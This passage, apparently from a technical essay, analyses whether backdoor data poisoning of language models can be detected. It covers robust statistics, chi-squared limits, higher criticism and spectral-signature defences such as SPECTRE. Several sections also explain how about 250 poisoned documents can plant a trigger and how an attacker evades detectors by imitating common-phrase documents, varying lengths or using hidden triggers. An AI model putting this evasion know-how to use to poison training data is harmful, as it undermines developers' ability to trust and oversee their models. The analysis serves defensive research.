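Using robust estimates in training does not guarantee protection against backdoors, even with a breakdown point near one half and a contamination fraction of only 0.00025%. The breakdown point concerns how far contamination can move a single estimate, but a language model has to learn a huge number of different things, many of them from only a few documents.

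Suppose we make the simple lookup program from the purple lighthouse example robust by having it predict whatever followed a phrase most often. Bad records must then outnumber good ones to change its answer. Only three clean passages contain the phrase, so four poisoned ones are enough. The tolerance of one half applies to the records that bear on this prediction, not to the whole dataset.

The change also barely affects any average over ordinary inputs. If three inputs in 100 million contain the trigger and the model goes from always right to always wrong on them, its average error rises by 0.00000003.

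In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) studied two-class classifiers where a trigger can move an input into a region where clean data never occur. They proved that, under certain conditions, a model trained to fit all its data will classify clean inputs accurately and still give the attacker's answer on most inputs with the trigger. The number of poisoned samples that guarantees this depends on the complexity of the model class and how reliable the attacker wants the backdoor to be, but not on the dataset size *n*. They pointed out that the poisoned fraction can therefore be vanishingly small. Souly and colleagues found something similar in language models four years later.

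Whether such an attack is possible depends on a property that Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity. This is roughly the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs on which a model can learn arbitrary answers while still being right on clean data. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the result that if this capacity is zero for the inputs a trigger can produce, the attack can't succeed. A language model with billions of parameters is unlikely to have this protection, because it can memorise rare passages.

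Robust averages are more likely to help in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. The server can combine these updates with a median, or with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. One malicious participant among 20 is 5% of the total, a much larger share than 250 documents in 100 million.

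Even there, the evidence is mixed. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, found that medians and trimmed means do not effectively stop attackers who take part in several rounds of training. But in *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for oilfield networks, a trimmed mean cut the attack's success rate from 100% under plain averaging to about 5%. The study's own filter let every attack through because the malicious changes were small and pointed in much the same direction as the honest ones.

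### What robust statistics can still do

Robust statistics is more useful for finding poison if the analyst also examines individual records. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend fitting the majority of the data robustly, then measuring how far each record deviates from that fit.

Their five measurements show why the order matters. A common rule flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. The mistyped 63.1 is only 1.79 standard deviations away because it raised both the mean and the standard deviation, the latter from 0.035 to 25.41, an effect statisticians call masking. When Rousseeuw and Hubert used the median and a robust measure of spread, the same value got a score of 1,277.5.

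Masking is much less of a danger in our example. With five records, no value can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, however large the typing error. With 250 identical outliers among 100 million records, the limit is about 632 standard deviations. The attacker has too few documents to change what counts as normal, so a developer can trust the baseline and score each document against it.

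If clean scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff of 2.5 flags about 1.2 million clean documents. Raising the cutoff to 4.7 reduces that to about 250, and if all the poison still scored above the cutoff, half of the flagged documents would be poisoned. Measurements of real text often have more extreme values than a bell curve, so there would probably be more false alarms. Either cutoff can catch the poisoned documents only if they look unusual in whatever the developer measures.

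*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes robust estimation and outlier detection as essentially equivalent problems, but only for the outliers "that matter", which are those that would distort the fit. A robust fit exposes these outliers, and removing them makes an ordinary fit safe. The 250 poisoned documents may greatly change how a model responds to a trigger without affecting the fit, so this equivalence doesn't guarantee that a developer will find them.

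### Constant and shrinking fractions

Many results in robust statistics assume that the fraction of bad records, ε, stays constant as the dataset grows. Some conclusions reverse if the number of bad records stays at 250 instead.

Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, proved that the median does not converge to the right value when a constant fraction of the data is contaminated in one direction. If 1% of the records are bad and all of them are too large, the median ends up about 0.013 standard deviations too high. If the number of bad records stays at 250, both their fraction and the error shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. Klooster and Nielsen call the approaches based on constant and vanishing fractions "not compatible", and criticise the common practice of choosing an estimator by combining results from both.

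*Higher order asymptotics for the MSE of the sample median* (2010) covers an intermediate case, in which the contaminated fraction falls in proportion to 1/√*n*. The number of bad records then grows with √*n*, and their effect shrinks at the same rate as the sampling noise. In our example that would be around 10,000 records. The effect of a fixed number of bad records shrinks faster than the noise. Dalalyan and Minasyan showed that a robust estimator can eventually be as accurate as if there were no contamination, provided ε² becomes sufficiently small compared with *p*/*n*. In our example, with *p* = 1,000, ε² is already 1.6 million times smaller than *p*/*n*.

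A set of 250 bad records may still be detectable. If clean values always lie between 0 and 10 and the bad ones are all 1,000, the median barely moves, but the maximum reveals them. Huber's error rate applies to the worst possible Q for estimating a mean, whereas real poison has a particular Q, perhaps with the same phrase in every document. Testing can also be easier than estimation. Canonne and colleagues note that, on clean data, checking whether *p* means are all zero takes a number of records proportional to √*p*, while estimating them takes a number proportional to *p*. Tests for a shrinking contaminated fraction therefore need their own theory, in which detectability depends on *k*, *n* and how much the bad records differ from the clean ones.

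## When can any test tell that a few records are contaminated?

A test for contamination decides between two explanations of the same *n* records. Either they all come from the clean distribution P, or they come from Huber's mixture, (1−ε)P + εQ. The test can raise a false alarm on clean data or miss poison. The sum of these two error rates measures the test's quality. It is 0 for a perfect test and 1 for tossing a coin without looking at the data.

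Studies of backdoor defences often leave out the false-alarm half of this total. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) noted in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that researchers test almost all defences only on backdoored models, and don't report how often the defences flag clean models.

### One impossible record is enough

Detection can be possible even when *k* is small. If the totals in clean bank statements always add up and the totals in poisoned ones don't, one wrong total proves that the dataset is contaminated, whether it contains a thousand statements or a trillion. Even a summary that gives only the number of wrong totals would reveal the poison.

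Only some of the poisoned records have to be impossible in this way. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) showed that detection is reliable if the expected number of impossible records keeps growing with the dataset. In practice, a handful of impossible records is enough. If 2% of poisoned statements had wrong totals, 250 poisoned statements would include five with wrong totals on average, and the chance of including none would be about 0.6%.

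The tester must know exactly which records P can't produce. For bank statements, the tester can identify these with arithmetic, but people publish almost anything on the web, including gibberish, so hardly any web document is impossible. Poisoned web pages are usually possible under P but much more likely under Q, so detection depends on how much more likely they are.

### The chi-squared limit

For each possible record *x*, let *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) be the ratio of its probability under Q to its probability under P. The *chi-squared divergence* χ²(Q,P) is the average of (*q*/*p* − 1)² over clean records. It is zero if Q and P are the same, and infinite if Q produces records that P never does. Suppose the poison always falls within a particular 1% of the clean distribution and is spread over that 1% just as clean records are. Then the ratio is 100 inside that 1% and 0 outside, so the divergence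 is 99.

This number limits every possible test. The argument starts with how much likelier one record is under the mixture than under P:

*L*(*x*) = 1 + ε(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) − 1).

Over clean records, *L* averages 1 and *L*² averages 1 + ε²χ²(Q,P). If the records are independent, the ratio for the whole dataset is the product of the *n* separate ratios, and its average square is (1 + ε²χ²(Q,P))^*n*. Subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions of complete datasets. Since 1 + *x* is never more than e^*x*, and ε = *k*/*n*,

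(1 + ε²χ²(Q,P))^*n* − 1 ≤ exp(*k*²χ²(Q,P)/*n*) − 1.

We write *C* for the right-hand side. By a standard inequality, the two error rates of any test add up to at least 1 − ½√*C*. If *k*²χ²(Q,P)/*n* is close to zero, so is *C*, and no test does much better than random guessing.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses this calculation to study audits that check whether a language model's training data included a test's questions. The paper also proves that the threshold is the same when the number of contaminated items is fixed as when each item is contaminated independently at random.

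The threshold is χ²(Q,P) = *n*/*k*², which in our example is 100,000,000/62,500 = 1,600. The table shows the highest detection rate the limit allows for a test that raises a false alarm on at most 5% of clean datasets.

| χ²(Q,P) | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 10% |
| 160 | 21% |
| 1,600 | 71% |

Guessing without looking at the data would already detect 5%. Real tests may do much worse than the limits in the table. A large divergence also does not guarantee that any test works, because a few extreme records that are very rare under Q can inflate the divergence.

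The limit is the same for someone who reads all 100 million documents and someone who reads only a summary, however much computing power they have, because processing data can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. *Tight Lower Bound for Linear Sketches of Moments* (2013), which is about very compact summaries of data, relies on this fact, known as the data-processing property. A summary can therefore lose evidence of poison but can't add any. With 250 poisoned documents in 10 billion, the threshold rises to 160,000 for both readers.

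### A phrase that also occurs naturally

Suppose that *c* clean documents contain the attacker's trigger, and that the poisoned documents look just like those *c* in every other way. Q is then the clean distribution restricted to documents with the phrase. The ratio *q*/*p* is *n*/*c* for documents that contain it and zero for the rest, so χ²(Q,P) is *n*/*c* − 1, or roughly *n*/*c*. Putting this into the limit gives

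*k*²χ²(Q,P)/*n* ≈ *k*²/*c*.

The size of the dataset cancels out. What matters is whether *c* is well above *k*², which is 62,500 for 250 poisoned documents.

If a phrase appears in about *c* documents, the count typically varies by √*c* through chance alone. For *c* = 62,500, that is 250, the same number the attacker adds. For a phrase in a million documents, the chance variation is about 1,000, so an extra 250 is too small to distinguish from it. For a phrase in 2,500 documents, the chance variation is 50, so an extra 250 would stand out clearly to someone who knew which phrase to check and how common it normally is.

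"Purple lighthouse", with three clean occurrences, is far from this limit. An attacker can get past it by choosing a common phrase and imitating the documents that contain it, but clean examples of a common trigger can outweigh the poison in training, as we saw earlier. The payload also usually makes the poisoned documents differ from clean ones, which raises χ²(Q,P).

### The detection boundary

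The chi-squared limit shows when detection is impossible, and statisticians have studied simple models to find out when it is possible. One such model is the *sparse mixture*, in which the contaminated share shrinks as the dataset grows. In the best-known version, which the mathematician Yuri Ingster analysed in the 1990s, each record has one score. Clean scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and contaminated scores follow the same curve shifted upwards by μ.

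Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, write the number of contaminated records and the shift as

*k* = *n*^(1−β) and μ = √(2*r* log *n*),

where log is the natural logarithm. The exponent β measures rarity. At β = ½ there are √*n* contaminated records, and at β = 1 there is only one. The number *r* measures strength, and at *r* = 1 the shift is about as large as the highest clean score. Our example has β = 0.70.

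The *detection boundary* is the line between signals that some test can detect and signals that no test can. In this model it is

*r* = β − ½ for β between ½ and ¾,

*r* = (1 − √(1−β))² for β between ¾ and 1.

Above the boundary, the total error of the best test goes to 0 as *n* grows. Below it, the total goes to 1.

In terms of *k* and *n*, the boundary is at μ = √log(*n*/*k*²) for β up to ¾. The chi-squared limit gives the same boundary, because two bell curves a distance μ apart have a chi-squared divergence of exp(μ²) − 1. For rarer contamination, the boundary is at μ = √(2 log *n*) − √(2 log *k*), which is slightly stricter.

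The table gives the shift needed for 250 contaminated records, in standard deviations. The last column is the shift that would move the overall average by three times its typical chance variation.

| Records | Detection boundary | Boundary for a test of the highest score alone | Shift that moves the average noticeably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.7 | 1.9 | 12 |
| 100 million | 2.7 | 2.7 | 120 |
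| 10 billion | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1,200 |

When the dataset grows 10,000-fold, the shift needed to detect contamination from the average grows 100-fold, while the detection boundary only doubles. The average includes chance variation from all the clean records, whereas a test of only the high scores compares them with the few clean records that score equally high.

Averaging a different quantity doesn't solve the problem if that quantity is generic. Fisher's method, a classical way to combine many tests, adds up the logarithms of their p-values. A record's *p-value* is the chance that a clean record would score at least as high. Donoho and Jin proved that Fisher's method fails in this model whenever there are fewer than about √*n* contaminated records (10,000 for our dataset) and *r* is at most 1. In *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, Arias-Castro and Wang (2013) likewise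 call the t-test, the standard test of an average, "grossly suboptimal" for such rare contamination.

An average can still detect contamination if it measures the right quantity, such as the count of documents containing "purple lighthouse". Shihab and colleagues show that averaging the likelihood ratio *q*/*p* itself reaches the chi-squared limit, up to a constant factor, when the divergence stays bounded. But computing that ratio requires knowing Q.

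Cai and Wu proved that when contaminated scores shift by varying amounts within a fixed range, the largest shifts determine the boundary. Contaminated scores can also be detectable without a higher average if they are more spread out than clean ones. With β = 0.70, a standard deviation about 1.8 times the clean one is enough in theory.

### Higher criticism, step by step

The best test for contamination uses the shift and the contamination fraction, but a defender knows neither. *Higher criticism*, a test that checks whether a large collection of p-values contains too many small ones, reaches the same detection boundary without using either number.

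The idea comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level. An older colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed measuring the gap between the actual and expected numbers in standard deviations, and suggested taking a value of 2 or more as a sign that some of the effects were real. In this example the value is −0.43.

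Donoho and Jin extended this from the 5% level to all levels at once. For a dataset of documents, the procedure is as follows.

1. Give each document a score and convert it into a p-value.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. For the *i*-th smallest p-value, *p*, compare the actual share of p-values up to that point, *i*/*n*, with the expected share, which is *p* itself. Divide the gap by its typical chance variation: √*n* · (*i*/*n* − *p*) / √(*p*(1−*p*)).
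4. Take the largest result over the smaller half of the p-values, and raise the alarm if it exceeds a critical value.

Suppose the 250 poisoned documents score 4 standard deviations above average. The table shows what the test would typically find in our dataset at different cutoffs.

| Cutoff score | Clean documents above it | Chance variation | Extra documents due to poison | Extra divided by variation |
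|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,275,000 | 1,490 | 239 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 135,000 | 367 | 210 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3,170 | 56 | 125 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 29 | 5.4 | 40 | 7.4 |
| 5.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 17 | 12 |

The same poison moves the average score by only a tenth of its chance variation. Most of the poisoned documents score below a cutoff of 5, but so few clean documents score above it that the 40 poisoned ones there stand out.

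Donoho and Jin (2015) used simulations to find the critical values in a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. The smallest p-values can produce very large results by chance, so Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring any below 1/*n*. For 125,000 tests, this lowers the critical value for a 1% false-alarm rate from 9.92 to 3.99. Critical values barely rise with the number of tests, so a result of 7.4 would be a clear alarm.

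However, ignoring too many small p-values would be a mistake. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) shows that a test that leaves out the strictest levels can miss very rare signals, no matter how strong they are. At Tukey's original 5% level, the number of flagged documents in our dataset varies by about 2,200 by chance, so 250 poisoned documents would not be noticeable even if they all had enormous scores. Their effect can exceed ordinary chance variation only at levels stricter than about one in 1,600.

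Detecting that some documents are poisoned doesn't identify which ones. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) describes separate boundaries for detecting that signals exist, finding some of them, and classifying nearly all records correctly, each harder to reach than the one before. In the table's example, a developer who read everything above a cutoff of 5 would read 69 documents and find 40 of the 250 poisoned ones. To find 210, they would have to read 135,000.

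### How far to trust the boundary

The boundary applies in the limit of an infinitely large dataset, and 100 million records is too few for it to be accurate. At our boundary of 2.7, the best place to look is, in theory, at about twice the shift, or 5.4. Few poisoned records score that high, but an even smaller fraction of clean ones do. In our example, about 3.3 clean records and 0.9 poisoned ones would score above 5.4, and an excess of one record is too small to recognise. A shift of 3.5 would typically put about two clean records and six poisoned ones above 5.5, which is suspicious, and a shift of 4 makes the excess obvious.

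Donoho and Jin warn that the datasets required close to the boundary "can become enormous". In one of their calculations, 100,000 of 10 billion records are contaminated, and the contaminated records are shifted by 1.5 standard deviations. This case is well above the boundary, yet the expected result at the best cutoff is only 2.29, less than the rough figure of 2.50 they give for the largest result on clean data.

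Their smaller simulation was more successful. They replaced 1,000 of a million clean scores with scores shifted by about 2 standard deviations and repeated this 100 times. The values of the higher criticism statistic were well separated from those on clean data. But 1,000 is exactly √*n*, which is only just rare enough to count as sparse, and even the average would move by about twice its standard error. Detecting 250 contaminated records would be harder.

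Shihab and colleagues also found that large-sample formulas can mislead. They measured how well a score separated questions a model had seen from those it had not, and used this to predict how often an audit would detect contamination. The predicted curves fit the results well in six settings. But a standard large-sample formula for choosing the number of questions failed in all nine settings where their control data had passed its checks. Simulating the actual test gave safer answers, and a developer could do the same by planting harmless test documents in a copy of the dataset.

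### What if the clean distribution is uncertain?

All these results assume that the tester knows P, and detecting rare contamination requires knowing it extremely precisely. In the example with a shift of 4, the test raises an alarm because 69 documents score above the cutoff of 5, when clean text should produce only 29. If ordinary web pages produced 69 such scores on their own, a clean dataset would give the same count as the poisoned one. An error of 40 documents in 100 million in the model of clean text is therefore enough to cause a false alarm.

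A genetics example shows how much the choice of P can matter. Donoho and Jin's review applies higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia. When they assumed that genes unrelated to the difference would follow a bell curve, the chance of such a strong result without any real difference was about 0.005%. When they estimated that chance by shuffling the actual data, it was about 1%, or 200 times as high, which is still evidence of a difference but much weaker.

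*Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) studies tests that allow for such errors. Its motivating example is particle physics, where researchers look for new particles by comparing collisions with an imperfect simulation. A *tolerant test* treats every distribution within a set distance of P as clean. One common distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. By that measure, the mixture with 250 poisoned documents is at most ε, or 0.0000025, away from P. If a test tolerates errors larger than that in every direction, the poisoned dataset counts as clean by definition.

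Some tests tolerate errors in P better than others. Kania and colleagues compare two ways to check whether a list of *d* noisy numbers is centred on zero: summing their squares and summing their absolute values. If P is exactly right, the two tests are about equally good at detecting a given total deviation. But the absolute-value test can tolerate an error in P about *d*^(1/4) times as large without losing power, which is a factor of 10 when *d* is 10,000.

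A test can also work with partial knowledge of P. Arias-Castro and Wang assume only that clean scores are symmetric around zero and that contamination pushes scores upwards. Their test sorts the records by distance from zero and works inwards from the most extreme, comparing the numbers of positive and negative scores at each step. These numbers should stay roughly equal if the data is clean. In our example with a shift of 4, about 69 records would score above 5 and 29 below −5. That is a difference of 40, whereas chance would typically produce about 10. The test reaches the same detection boundary as higher criticism in the bell-curve model. However, measurements of text are seldom symmetric. For example, a document can be 10,000 words longer than average but not 10,000 words shorter.

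A test can also learn what is normal from data known to be clean. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) presents a practical test that does this, but does not establish the minimum amount of clean data such a test needs.

Even knowing P exactly isn't enough to detect every attack. Pichler and colleagues proved that if there are infinitely many possible records, then for any detector that knows P but not Q, there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if Q is very different from P, as long as the two overlap a little.

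For example, suppose P makes every possible document equally likely, and the attacker secretly picks a tenth of them and draws all the poison from that list. Someone with the list would see that too many of the dataset's documents are on it. Without the list, each poisoned document looks like any other random document, and the only clue would be the same document appearing twice. Repeats become likely only when the dataset is about as large as the square root of the number of possible documents. For texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that square root has about 2,500 digits.

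This rules out a universal detector, but an attacker who wants a working backdoor can't scatter poison completely at random. The poisoned documents have to share something the model can learn, such as a trigger followed by a payload, and a detector can rely on that assumption. Pichler and colleagues also stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

### Heavy tails and clumps

Higher criticism counts the records that score above a cutoff. This works well when very high scores are extremely rare among clean records, as they are with a bell curve. Many real quantities have much heavier tails. Under a *power law*, the share of records above a high value *t* falls in proportion to *t*^(−*a*), so with *a* = 2, doubling *t* cuts the share only to a quarter. If document lengths followed a power law, some clean documents would always be far longer than the poisoned ones, and they would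 all add noise to the count.

*Detection of Sparse Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Ying, 2018) showed that under power laws, higher criticism does not reach the detection boundary, and neither does any other test that only counts records above cutoffs. A *scan statistic* does reach it, by counting the records in each interval and looking for one that contains too many. If 250 poisoned documents are all about 20,000 words long, a scan compares them only with other documents of about that length, so clean documents of 50,000 words don't affect the comparison.

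Their formulas can be rewritten in terms of *n*/*k*², which also appears in the chi-squared limit. Ignoring constants and slowly changing factors, tests with a cutoff need a shift of (*n*/*k*²)^(1/*a*), while scans need (*n*/*k*²)^(1/(*a*+1)). The table applies these formulas to our example, measuring shifts in units of the typical spread of clean scores.

| Tail exponent *a* | Shift needed by tests with a cutoff | Shift needed by a scan |
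|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 |

The scan's advantage depends on the poisoned scores forming a clump. In this model, their distribution has the same shape as that of the clean scores but is shifted, so most of them are close together. An attacker could make the clump harder to detect by varying the lengths of the poisoned documents.

Arias-Castro and Ying tested scans and higher criticism on simulated datasets of 30,000 records. Scans did better when the tails were heavy and higher criticism when they were lighter, although in theory scans should do better for all of these distributions once the dataset is large enough. Both methods needed larger shifts than the theory predicted. They could not easily test more than 30,000 records because their scans check an interval for every pair of records. For 100 million documents that would be about 5,000 trillion intervals,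 although a developer could check far fewer by dividing the scores into fixed ranges.

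## Can spectral signatures find a few hundred poisoned records?

Higher criticism and similar tests need a score for each record that is higher for poisoned records than for clean ones, but they don't provide a way to compute it without knowing the trigger. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed getting the score from the poisoned model itself. If a model has learned a backdoor, the trigger must affect its internal calculations somewhere, so a developer can look for records that have an unusual effect on them.

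### How the method works

The method was designed for image classifiers, which sort images into labelled classes. It uses each image's *representation*, the vector of internal activations that a trained network produces for that image.

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the records with the same label and compute their representations.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average.
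4. Find the direction in which the centred representations vary most. In linear algebra, this is the top singular vector.
5. Score each record by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the records with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned records the developer expects. Do the same for every other label.
7. Train a new network from scratch on what is left.

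Suppose some of the training images show planes with a small mark and carry the label "bird". Nothing else in these images suggests a bird, so the network can fit the label only by giving the mark a lot of weight. The mark then shifts the network's representations of all these images in the same direction. A *spectral signature* is the trace that poisoned records leave in the direction along which the representations vary most.

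### Results on small images

Tran and his co-authors tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The networks still classified about 92% to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, and with 250 poisoned images the trigger worked on 74% to 99.8% of marked test images.

The removal step caught all the poisoned images in nine of the 18 runs with 250 of them, and missed 57 in the worst run. The retrained networks put marked images in the attacker's class at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data did. This was true even in the worst run, presumably because 57 poisoned images were too few to keep the backdoor.

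The method worked best against the strongest backdoors. In each of the 12 runs where the trigger worked more than 95% of the time, it left at most one poisoned image. It left more than one in five runs, all among the six where the trigger worked less than 90% of the time. This fits the explanation above, since a network that relies heavily on the mark also separates the marked images more clearly.

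Removing 375 images from each of ten classes discards 3,750 images. At least 3,500 of these are clean, which is 7% of the clean training set, but accuracy on ordinary images barely changed.

Tran and colleagues needed the trained representations because the same calculation on raw pixels gave a signal too weak to detect. Clean and poisoned images also overlapped on simpler scores computed from the representations, such as their length or their position along a random direction.

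To check whether more variety among the clean images would hide the poison, they also merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class and poisoned it with cars. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. However, a class with two kinds of animal is still far less varied than web data.

### How far apart must the two groups be?

The paper includes a lemma that says when the method is sure to work. Let Δ be the distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one, and suppose neither group has a standard deviation above σ in any direction. If

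Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cutoff along the top direction separates the groups almost completely. Fewer than a fraction ε of the clean records lie beyond it, and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones lie within it.

The poison adds ε(1−ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If this is large enough compared with σ², the top direction points roughly along that line.

When poison makes up 5% of a class, the lemma requires a distance of √120σ, or about 11σ. In our example of 250 documents in 100 million, 6/ε is 2.4 million, so the required distance is about 1,550σ.

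This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The lemma limits only the variance of the clean data, not its shape, so it has to cover extreme cases. For instance, 250 clean documents could form a clump 632σ from the average. They would add only about σ² to the variance (0.0000025 × 632² ≈ 1), so the assumption allows them. Poison has to be much further out to be distinguishable from such a clump. If the clean data follow a bell curve in every direction, there are no such clumps, and a much smaller distance may be enough.

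A second version of the lemma, for finite datasets, requires on the order of *d* log *n*/ε records, where *d* is the number of values in each representation. At least *d* log *n* of them must be poisoned. With *d* = 4,096, that is about 75,000 poisoned records in our example, ignoring constants, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who uses 250, however far their representations are from the clean ones. However, the method worked in the CIFAR-10 experiments, which did not meet this condition either. They had 5,000 images per class, and the condition requires around 700,000.

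### When the top direction begins to show the poison

Random matrix theory, which studies large tables of random numbers, gives a more realistic estimate. Suppose the clean representations follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ in all *d* directions. The poison adds about εΔ² to the variance in one direction. With unlimited data, that direction would always have the largest variance, however small the addition. But chance makes some directions look more variable than others when there are only *n* records, and the poisoned direction has to stand out from these.

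The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is the variance along the top direction. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found that it separates from the others only if the true variance in some direction exceeds σ²(1 + √(*d*/*n*)). Below that threshold, the largest eigenvalue settles at the same value as in clean data. For poison, the condition is εΔ² > σ²√(*d*/*n*). Putting in ε = *k*/*n* gives

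Δ² > σ²√(*dn*)/*k*.

In our example with *d* = 4,096, √(*dn*) is 640,000. Dividing by 250 gives 2,560, whose square root is about 50, so the poison begins to affect the top eigenvalue noticeably at a distance of about 50σ, a thirtieth of what the lemma requires.

Baik and his co-authors proved their result for complex numbers and conjectured the same threshold for real ones. Bloemendal and Virág (2010), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, proved the conjecture for a single unusual direction, the case that matters here. These results concern datasets where *d* and *n* grow in proportion, but our *n* is more than 24,000 times *d*. *Spiked Singular Values and Vectors under Extreme Aspect Ratios* (2021) shows that such transitions also occur in tables with one dimension much larger than the other.

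A larger dataset makes 250 poisoned documents harder to detect, because the extra variance they add shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, while the detection threshold shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*. More data would help if the extra variance were fixed. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (Sakuma and Valeau, 2026) points out that any fixed amount eventually becomes visible if *n* grows much faster than *d*.

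The table compares the distances needed for 250 poisoned records when *d* = 4,096. The last column gives the Δ for a simpler method, which sorts records by their overall distance from the average. At that Δ, half of the poisoned records lie beyond a cutoff that only 250 clean records exceed.

| Records | Lemma's guarantee | Top eigenvalue begins to show poison | Sorting by overall distance |
|---|---|---|---|
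| 5,000 | 11σ | 4σ | 12σ |
| 1 million | 155σ | 16σ | 18σ |
| 100 million | 1,550σ | 51σ | 20σ |
| 10 billion | 15,500σ | 160σ | 22σ |

In a class of 5,000, the top direction is much more sensitive than sorting by distance. In our dataset it is less sensitive, and the two methods are equally sensitive at about 1.6 million records. The 50σ limit therefore applies to detection with the top eigenvalue, and other methods may detect smaller shifts. A developer who already knew the poison's direction could score the documents along it, and the detection boundary suggests that a shift of 3 or 4σ would then be enough.

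Sorting by distance works in the table because the poisoned records vary as much as the clean ones and also have the shift. If they were nearly identical and lay 64σ from the average, the typical distance of a clean record here, only the top direction would reveal them.

At a fixed distance, the number of poisoned records needed to make the top eigenvalue stand out grows in proportion to √(*dn*). With Δ = 10σ, that number is 6,400 for 100 million documents and 64,000 for 10 billion. The attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments needed about 250 poisoned records at every size they tried.

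### Natural clusters

The representations of real documents vary more in some directions than in others, because each language, genre and template shifts them in its own direction.

Suppose a tenth of the documents are code, and their average representation is 10σ from that of the others. This difference adds 0.1 × 0.9 × (10σ)² = 9σ² to the variance in one direction. The 250 poisoned documents at 50σ add about 0.006σ², roughly 1,400 times less. The top direction would therefore separate code from prose, and code documents would get the highest scores.

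Looking at more directions helps only up to a point. A genre with only 10,000 documents, such as chess commentary, would add more variance than the poison if the genre were 10σ from the rest of the data. The web may contain a great many such groups, and the developer would have to check their directions before reaching the poison's.

The same problem can occur within a single class of images. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the poison commonly lies in directions where the images vary little, while the top direction reflects an ordinary difference between clean images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a similar network and a simple trigger. The original method cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 0.4% with 500 poisoned images, but only from 89% to 88% with 250.

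This need not contradict Tran and colleagues' results with 250 images, because the outcome depends heavily on the trigger. Against another attack in the same paper, the original method removed all 250 poisoned images, but only one when there were 125. One would expect such a sudden drop near a threshold, although real images don't satisfy the assumptions behind the formula.

### Levelling the clean data first

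Hayase and colleagues proposed SPECTRE, which is meant to remove the ordinary differences between records before looking for poison. It first reduces the representations from 4,096 dimensions to at most about 100, then uses robust statistics to estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data. With these estimates, it rescales the data so that the clean part varies equally in every direction (whitening). Finally, it gives each record a score that combines several of the directions in which the data still varies most, and removes the records with the highest scores.

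With 250 poisoned images and the simple trigger, SPECTRE cut the attack's success rate to 0.1%. Without whitening, the procedure found 131 of the 250 poisoned images. Whitening with the ordinary covariance raised this to 203, and whitening with the robust estimate raised it to 249 because the robust estimate avoids masking.

Choosing the number of dimensions was difficult. With 20 dimensions, SPECTRE missed all the poison in its worst experiment, and with 100 it found 4%. When an automatic rule chose the number, SPECTRE found 98% on average and 87% at worst.

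In theory, the robust estimate needs on the order of *d*²/ε² records, which is almost 7 billion for representations of this size with 5% poison, so SPECTRE has to reduce the dimensions first. As with the lemma, the method worked even though the conditions that guarantee it were far from met.

None of these experiments tests a poisoned share close to 250 documents in 100 million. One of the harder tests had 62 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, a share about 5,000 times larger. Even a developer who knew the clean covariance exactly and whitened the data perfectly would still face the 50σ threshold of the model with equal variance in every direction. Reducing the data to 100 dimensions would lower the threshold to 20σ, but only if the reduction kept the poison's direction. SPECTRE keeps the directions with the most variance, and poison at 20σ adds just 0.001σ² to the variance in its direction.

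### Poison that does not stand apart

All these methods assume that the network gives poisoned and clean records clearly different representations. This assumption, called *latent separability*, doesn't hold for every attack.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. The poisoned class contained 100 of these images (11%) and 800 clean ones. The researchers applied the method to that class alone and had it flag 135 images. In eight of ten tests, it flagged no poisoned images. It flagged eight in one of the other tests and 55 in the other. Random selection would have found about 15 each time.

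The researchers blame the lack of separation between the poisoned and clean images, and the share of poison was not the problem. Their setup may have contributed to the lack of separation, because they retrained only the network's last layer on the poisoned data. The earlier layers, which produce the representations, could not learn to separate the two.

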